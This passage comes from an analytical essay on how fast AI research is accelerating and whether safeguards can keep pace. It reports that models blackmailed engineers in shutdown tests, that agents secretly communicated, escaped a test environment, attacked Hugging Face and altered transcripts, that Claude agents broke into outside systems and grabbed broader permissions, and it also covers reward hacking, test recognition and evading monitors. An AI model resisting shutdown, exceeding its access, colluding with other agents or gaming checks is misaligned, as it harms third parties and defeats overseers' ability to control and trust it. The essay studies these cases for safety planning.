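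It is also easy to underestimate how fast progress will be. After three steps of the accelerating case, progress is about twice as fast as at the start. Someone who assumed it would stay at that speed would expect the remaining seven steps to take about 21 months, but they take 12.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Some of the recent acceleration probably has little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, including METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI thinks the cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

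*METR Time Horizons* reports that progress on Epoch's index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing about tenfold each year, doubling about every three and a half months. The essay concludes that at least one of three things must be true: AI will max out the benchmarks without reaching AGI, progress will slow considerably in 2026 and 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

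Companies now say that using AI to do AI research is contributing to faster progress. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

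Thomas Kwa used the eightfold figure to test whether the rest of an engineer's job is a strict bottleneck. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and every piece of useful code requires a fixed amount of the other work. Even if writing code became instantaneous, they could only double their output. An eightfold increase suggests either that extra code can replace some of the other work or that much of the extra code is waste. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One commenter on the argument describes a team that can now try out more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

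Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a METR study that relied on more than code. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period began in March 2024, so if Epoch's index is right about early 2024, Anthropic has roughly doubled a pace that was already fast.

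METR offers two explanations for why the figure drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get most of the questions right. AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

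When Anthropic released its Mythos model in the spring, Todd cautioned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company might not be able to sustain, could explain it. METR's findings at Anthropic have since made that explanation unlikely.

If AI is doubling the rate of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra explains why. A model's overall ability depends on both the computing power that goes into training and the quality of the algorithms, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. Suppose that each used to supply half of the growth. To double total growth while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast:

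½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. With a fixed supply of computing power, the rate of discovery then rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range at this stage is four to nine times as much labour, and it rises to perhaps ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first and later ones take more work.

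Anthropic's staff say informally that the company's internal models make them about twelve times faster, which fits surprisingly well. But it would be unwise to rely heavily on such reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.

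### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's finding into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
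| Extend the speed-up that each further point on Epoch's index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes that progress gets no faster. Even if the feedback loop stopped strengthening today, Lifland and colleagues would expect AI to outdo human researchers by the end of 2027. The full model gives an earlier date partly because it allows for further automation. Its date gets later when the forecasters also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, because this rules out some of the fastest runs.

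The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so one error could move many of the dates together. The forecasters published quickly and say their modelling may contain mistakes, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. They also haven't worked out why their August model badly missed the acceleration, and their modelling could be wrong in the other direction by next summer.

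Still, the direction of the surprise is informative. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of that scenario. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that some of the slowing measures under discussion would delay the group's milestones by a few days to a few months.

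### What could hold it back

Cotra's calculation also contains a good argument for the other side. In the version where computing power and algorithms each supplied half of the growth, doubling the pace took nine times as much research labour. Reaching four times the original pace would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the original labour. Reaching eight times the pace would take 225 times the labour. Each further doubling multiplies the labour needed by roughly five, and by more if we account for ideas getting harder to find. It would also take more labour if experiments matter more than Cotra assumes.

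But AI labour can grow very fast. Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI progressed 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. In Cotra's simple model, this means effective research labour rose from about two to nearly six times the human level in half a year. At that rate, the next fivefold increase would take about nine months. Limits on computing power would be slowing the acceleration considerably, but not stopping it.

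A stricter bottleneck could come from work that AI can't do. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people still had to do the other tenth at their old speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. METR's finding that AI can't yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training supports this argument for now. But the limit disappears once AI learns to do the remaining tenth, and progress could then speed up abruptly after seeming to level off.

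Slow experiments limit how short each step can get. A training run takes time even if an AI designed it in an afternoon, and the company can't run all its experiments at once because researchers need some results before they can decide what to try next. The three-month minimum in the ten-step example represents this limit, and it more than doubled the warning period. The real minimum could be much shorter if researchers learn to get the same answers from smaller experiments.

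METR found neither an obvious bottleneck nor strong diminishing returns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR looked. Mowshowitz expected the result, but many well-informed people didn't. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

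Slow adoption is perhaps the best-supported bottleneck, but it does little to slow research, since an AI company can use its own model without waiting for hospitals or shipping firms to adopt it. The results of that research may also come before wide adoption. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, and they list new weapons of mass destruction among the consequences.

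The two sides should expect different things in 2027. If the feedback loop is strong, Anthropic's pace should climb well past twice its old rate, AI should begin to make important contributions to training without help, and the figure for all developers should rise from 1.4 towards Anthropic's. If bottlenecks dominate, staff should keep reporting larger speed-ups while the models improve no faster than they do now, and further gains would depend mainly on how quickly companies can get more chips. Sarma and colleagues say they would revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

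This gives only a rough idea of how long the warning period will be. Suppose that METR's November report is the first clear sign of danger from automated research, and that severe harm becomes possible with Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35 to 65 per cent chance that such AI will arrive before 2028, which implies roughly even odds of less than 14 months' warning. Strong bottlenecks could extend this to several years. The warning would be shorter if a Superhuman AI Researcher would already be dangerous.

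Some dangers could arrive sooner. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's estimate, and he made it while arguing for a slowdown. If it is right, the Hugging Face attack was the warning, and there could be a year or less from September to act on it.

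### How much of the warning outsiders get

These estimates measure warning time from when people inside a company can see the signs. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Anthropic's internal models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a one-off improvement and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. Adding the most recent internal model raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

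An AI company can run its models with far more computing power than any customer can, so the public may underestimate what even a released model can do. If the company uses a new model to help build the next one, the next one may be nearly finished by the time customers and outside researchers get to try the new model.

Anthropic's risk report from August 2026 shows how much a company's public statements can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor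 of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not have told from it how close the company was to a factor of two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months later, and METR could write it only because Anthropic had given it unusual access.

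Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and they think companies are best placed to track it. But they expect individual companies to be reluctant to share their findings because of competition and possible trouble with regulators. They also think annual assessments will come too late to be useful if AI development speeds up in the late 2020s.

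A four-month delay would shorten a 14-month warning to 10 months. It would matter more later in a takeoff, when each step is short. In the accelerating version of the ten-step example, steps eight, nine and ten take three months in total, so if outsiders learned about step seven four months late, the company would already have finished step ten.

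## Estimating how long safeguards take to prepare

The November forecasts imply roughly even odds that AI will outperform experts at almost everything less than 14 months after METR's report. Whether that is long enough depends on how much work the safeguards still need. At least six would have to be ready: training that makes a model behave well, tests that reveal when it doesn't, monitoring of what it does in use, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), a way of reporting incidents, and laws that bind companies unwilling to take part.

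These safeguards can partly compensate for one another. A model that occasionally cheats is less dangerous if a monitor catches it, and a mediocre monitor may be good enough for a model that almost never cheats. But the safeguards also depend on one another. A law that requires companies to prove their models are safe is of little use until somebody has a test that a dangerous model would fail.

### Training that holds in new situations

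Alignment training teaches a model to act as its developers intend. It would be ready if a model trained on some situations also behaved well in very different ones, and if researchers could show this with tests that differ from the training.

One well-documented attempt was to fix a fault in Claude 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In fictional scenarios, models from several companies, including Claude, sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the search for a remedy in *Teaching Claude Why*. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations, but this only cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

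Training on near copies of a test mostly improves the test score. Kutasov and colleagues found no improvement in separate audits, and they consider the method risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was trained this way. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

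Training the model on conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. These examples don't resemble the blackmail test, yet they produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Training on documents about a model's principles can help too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents of this kind, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. We therefore can't tell what a model has learned from its training examples just because they show good behaviour.

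Anthropic took about four months after Claude 4 to reach a model that passed the test, and six to reach one that behaved better more widely. It published these experiments in May 2026, about a year after Claude 4. The fault was also convenient to work on, because researchers could reproduce it at will and measure it with a single number. A general solution still seems some way off. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

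### Tests and interpretability

A test of alignment is ready when a badly behaved model would fail it. Such a test is hard to build because capable models can often tell when they are being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0 per cent misaligned on Anthropic's tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so the score was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

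Even an accurate test result applies only to the model tested. Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. In May 2026 it made these tests its second priority, behind research on how scheming arises. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

Interpretability could get around the problem of models that behave well only when watched. The most ambitious version would be ready when researchers could tell from a model's internal mechanisms what it will do and why. The teams best placed to achieve this have turned to nearer-term goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety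 immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The later part of that range falls outside a 14-month warning period.

Work on the nearer goals has produced a useful tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of its internal activity in words, and a second copy to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. The more accurate the rebuilt pattern, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

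However, this training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so auditors have to confirm what they suggest by other means. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, judges the tool good enough to use in audits as a source of hypotheses, which is much less than a reliable reading of what a model intends.

### Monitoring

A monitor is ready when it catches dangerous behaviour in time for someone to stop it, wherever the model is running. Companies rely heavily on AI monitors that read a model's actions and written reasoning. Researchers can look for gaps by trying to fool the monitors, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes a benchmark of evasive transcripts made for this purpose.

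A monitor that works today may not work on the next model. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors will have less written reasoning to check as they become more important. The time needed to prepare safeguards, N, can therefore go up as well as down.

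### How two companies handled their warnings

The argument that safeguards can come first assumes people will notice early signs of danger and act on them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, causing limited immediate damage. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider this the first real instance of AI escaping its developer's control.

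Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the 27 June alert.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
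| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide the tests can continue |
| 5 to 8 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the affected service; agents are back on the internet the day the work is finished |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
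| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings and new safety rules |

OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs within about two weeks, but the company took roughly seven more weeks to begin halting the tests. The people who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, so they treated the problem as an ordinary security fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that even after the attack, the company at first saw it mainly as a security issue. The company concluded only later that the models had been resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

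Some of the missing safeguards already existed. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It calculates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had spent weeks investigating, so the July version might have done worse. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it normally puts around ChatGPT could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test.

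This suggests that safeguards can be invented quickly, but that people are slow to use them. Under the new rules, staff should respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With such a rule in place, the 27 June alert might have stopped the tests two weeks before the attack, if the system had rated it severe enough.

Anthropic also found incidents months after they happened. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It announced this in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The incidents went back to April, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. In August, Anthropic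 found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed and that it was collecting to share with METR.

One of these break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months at a company that takes such risks seriously. But a warning at OpenAI led a competitor to find its own problems in just over a week. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed on 31 August. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the changes included real-time monitoring, better-isolated test environments and stricter controls on training.

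Companies may not get many more warnings that do so little harm. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators and published in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Others will also soon have models this capable. According to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, people in the field generally think open models are three to six months behind those that carried out the attack. Anyone can download an open model and sometimes remove its safeguards, so better monitoring at OpenAI would not protect against its misuse.

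### Incident reporting and law

Incident reporting would be ready if outsiders learned of serious incidents within days and independent investigators could then establish the cause. OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, two days after the alert on 19 July, but its explanation took longer. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared about a month later.

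METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what outsiders can do when a company cooperates. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also false, because agents had made small alterations to about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR checked.

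OpenAI was not required to give these researchers access. It could redact non-public information, and it set the scope, which excluded its own investigation and planned remedies. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the report, but it stands by its conclusions. A full inquiry would also examine which training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address it. METR expects that to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

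There has been some progress towards a more regular system. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China.

Law usually takes longer still. It is ready when the necessary duties are in force and a regulator can check that companies are meeting them. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the duties for "high-risk" systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that the Commission proposed postponing them on 19 November 2025. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun.

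The postponement therefore took effect just over eight months after it was proposed. The duties will start about three and a half years after the EU adopted them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for many systems, and Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 for those built into products. On the faster forecasts, AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work before either date.

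These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants and assessing loans, so they wouldn't have prevented the July attack even if they had taken effect on time. They are better evidence of how long it takes to put detailed rules into practice. A government could act faster in an emergency, but the eight-month figure comes from a law that gave businesses more time, and a law that imposed new burdens might meet more resistance.

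### When safeguards fall behind

The ten-step example shows how a short delay can grow. Take the accelerating case, where each step takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, and suppose that every step brings a new fault and that the safety team needs four months to develop and test a safeguard for it, about as long as Anthropic took to produce a model that passed the blackmail test. The team starts work only when the step appears, and deals with one fault at a time. If step k appears in month Aₖ, its safeguard is finished in month

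Fₖ = max(Aₖ, Fₖ₋₁) + 4.

| Step | Appears in month | Safeguard ready in month | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 18.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 26.8 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 23.7 | 34.8 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 26.8 | 46.8 | 20.0 |

For more than a year the team seems to be keeping up. Then new steps start arriving faster than it can prepare safeguards for them, and when step ten appears, it is only just finishing the safeguard for step five. The team works as fast at the end as at the beginning, so its productivity figures would not show that it was falling behind.

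Even if enough people were hired for separate teams to work on every fault at once, safeguards would be ready for only six of the ten steps when step ten appeared, because the lag would stay at four months while the last steps come in quick succession.

Speeding up the safety work would greatly reduce the lag. If each safeguard also took 80 per cent as long as the one before, no queue would form, and the lag at step ten would be about two weeks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason to think this is possible. In that study, AI agents looked for ways to train away ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on a single chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

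The qualification in that title is important, though, because researchers had already identified all ten faults and built public benchmarks for them, so the agents could check their own progress. Chen and colleagues contrast this with tasks that people find hard to judge, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go undetected. Faster research also doesn't help when a manager hasn't heard about an alert.

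The team in the example could also avoid falling behind by starting earlier, but it would need to know what the next fault will be before the model with that fault exists.

### What weaker systems can teach

Gradual progress is supposed to provide this knowledge, because working on each model should prepare researchers for the next. Some lessons carry over. The remedies Chen and colleagues tested still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained. Anthropic's advice conversations came from ordinary chat, but they improved how models behaved when they could act on their own.

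Other safety lessons have failed to carry over just as models gained new abilities. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of chat. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough while people mostly used models for conversation, but not once models could use tools to act. Nobody had known that the training needed to change, though the change was easy to make. Adding tools to the training examples helped considerably, even though the models had no need to use them.

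The swarm at OpenAI was another change of this kind. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because models had learned to cooperate on group tasks in training and then cooperated where they weren't supposed to. By pooling their discoveries, the agents could do far more than any one of them could alone. Some recognised that an action was out of bounds but then took up goals from other agents. A researcher could have studied a single weaker agent for years without seeing any of this.

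Lessons, then, seem to carry over fairly well when the next model is a larger version of the last, but badly when it can do a new kind of thing. Google DeepMind's continuity assumption is about the size of each improvement, but even a small improvement can be enough to let models act alone, recognise a test or work together. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

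Even a lesson that does carry over may not provide a solution. About a decade ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. They have known about the problem since then and worked hard on it, but according to OpenAI, agents trying to cheat on their tasks were a primary cause of the Hugging Face attack.

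### What an extra year or two is worth

Amodei thinks models have only recently become capable enough to teach researchers much about alignment. Proposals to pause AI go back to at least 2023, but he says they made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

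Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 supports part of this. Researchers working only with chatbots would probably have kept improving the chat-based training that later failed. But it also means the most informative models arrive late, when researchers have the least time to study them.

The argument about 2023 is weaker for safeguards that don't depend on studying a powerful model. Governments could have used a pause to set up incident reporting, and companies could have improved their security and decided who has the authority to stop a test. But they might also have wasted the time. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI even though it had more than two years between adopting them and the date they were due to start.

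The AI Futures Project agrees that more time would help but thinks a year or two is far too little. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress. He and his colleagues don't believe a year or two of research, even with AI's help, would be enough to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

The two sides partly have different goals in mind. Amodei wrote in September about greatly reducing the risk, which a company might do by fixing most of the faults it can find. Lifland is asking for high confidence about systems far beyond today's, which would require some assurance about faults nobody has seen yet. But they also disagree to some extent, because Amodei has since written that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

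They could be this far apart without disagreeing very much about how hard each piece of safety work is. In the ten-step example, the lag stays at four months if each step arrives at least four months after the one before. Spacing the steps this way adds 16 months to the total, which is well within Amodei's year or two. If each safeguard took eight months instead of four, keeping the lag at eight months would add more than four years. Anthropic's two remedies for blackmail took four and six months, and only the six-month one generalised.

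The next few generations of models should provide better evidence. If remedies developed on the models of 2026 still work on their successors, including those with new kinds of abilities, Amodei's estimate will look reasonable. If each new ability brings a fault that nobody had prepared for, as acting alone and working in swarms both did, a year or two would allow only a few more repairs.

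## Holding back autonomy in stages

A company whose safeguards aren't ready can still use a new model if it limits what the model may do on its own. The company can study the model's work in the meantime, so withholding autonomy may reduce N, the time that safeguards still need, as well as adding to R, the time that restraint provides.

### What a developer can withhold

When setting a model's autonomy, a developer decides separately how long it may work before a person checks on it, which tools and how much money it may use, whether it may do things nobody can undo, whether it may start other agents, and whether it may take part in AI research.

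How long an agent works unsupervised matters because its mistakes build on one another. If it misreads its instructions at nine o'clock, a supervisor who checks five minutes later will find one wrong paragraph. If the supervisor waits until after lunch, the agent will have written a wrong report and used it to write three others.

Restricting an agent's access to tools and money limits how much harm its mistakes can do, but agents sometimes try to get more access than a job requires. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company where Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing information and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In another case, Claude tried to shut down processes on a large scale and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips.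 An automated check stopped it both times. A developer could let an agent read and draft freely but require a person's approval for deletions like these, since nobody can restore the lost work.

Letting an agent start other agents can undermine its other limits. If an agent may spend £100 and start ten agents with the same permissions, and each of those starts ten more, the 111 agents can together spend £11,100. Limits on a single agent also don't cover what a group can do by cooperating, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

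Permission to use AI systems in AI research differs from other permissions because it can shorten the warning period. It is also the permission an AI company has most reason to grant.

Researchers have rated autonomy on scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea machines. For AI agents it adopts the five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the role left to the person.

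| Level | The person's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Person and agent plan and work together, and the person can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the person for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it fails or when an action is risky |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the person can read its logs or use an emergency off switch |

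The names can mislead. At Feng and colleagues' consultant level, the agent is in charge and the person gives advice, but another scale in *Defining AI Agents* has a level called "AI as a consultant", where the AI helps only when a person calls on it.

A single level also doesn't show how an agent's autonomy varies between tasks. A company might put an agent at level 5 for sorting files, level 4 for spending money and level 1 for anything related to training models. Sources even disagree about whether any existing agent belongs at the top level. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng and colleagues list two existing systems at level 5, including Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft.

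### Proposals to keep AI from acting alone

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for giving AI almost no autonomy. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes better than most people can but leaves the driving to them.

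Karnofsky divided the work of such software into two steps. The program calculates which action would score best, then either describes that action to a person or carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the steps, so they can build a program that only describes the action. He thought an AGI built this way could be extremely useful and far safer than one that acted. He also wrote that tool AGI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

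In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI by its high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to prevent only systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Developers could still build a highly intelligent system that does one job, or a general one that needs constant human oversight. For example, a model that could do any office job but had to ask before acting would not fully count as AGI. To enforce the limit, Aguirre proposes caps on computing power and strict liability, under which the developer of a system with all three properties pays for any harm it does, even if the developer was careful. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection.

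The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals to pursue in the world. It could also supervise agents by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm. An agent could go ahead only if the estimate was low enough.

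In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that risks to people grow as people give up more control to AI agents. They accept agents with partial autonomy but oppose developing systems that can write and run their own code without constraints set by a person.

These proposals would restrict autonomy to very different degrees. Mitchell and colleagues would permit most of the agents that businesses now use, provided people keep some control. Karnofsky's tools would leave every action to a person, which becomes a serious drawback once a model can take thousands of actions an hour.

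### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known reply to Karnofsky, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, is partly economic. A person who must approve every trade limits a firm's trading speed, no matter how fast its trading program becomes, so a competitor who removes that person can trade faster.

Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI improves. Suppose an agent works for nine minutes and a person then takes one minute to check the result. Removing the check would save 10 per cent of the time. If a later agent does the same work in 54 seconds and the check still takes a minute, the check accounts for more than half of the total, and removing it would make the process about twice as fast.

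Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can also always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, assuming it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument covers only performance, and an agent that performs better may still be more dangerous.

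Gwern doesn't think human checks would make tools safe. The more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and people who rely on one for long enough lose the skill to notice its mistakes, like drivers who follow their satnav. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but says "the pressure will always be there".

*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's claim as a testable forecast. The forecast looked right for a while, since ChatGPT only answered questions when it appeared in 2022. AI companies have since turned the same kind of model into agents that write software, browse the web and send messages. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives much the same explanation as Gwern, that users want agents and building them makes business sense.

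The claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Language models got much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, without acting or selecting their own training data, which favours Karnofsky's view. Reasoning models then improved in a way closer to what Gwern expected, through reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training rewards the successful ones.

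Karnofsky was right that people can separate calculating from acting. A user can still tell a coding agent to propose a plan without carrying it out. But he was wrong to expect that most developers and users would want to stop at the plan, and nothing about the technology forces them to.

### Two staged releases

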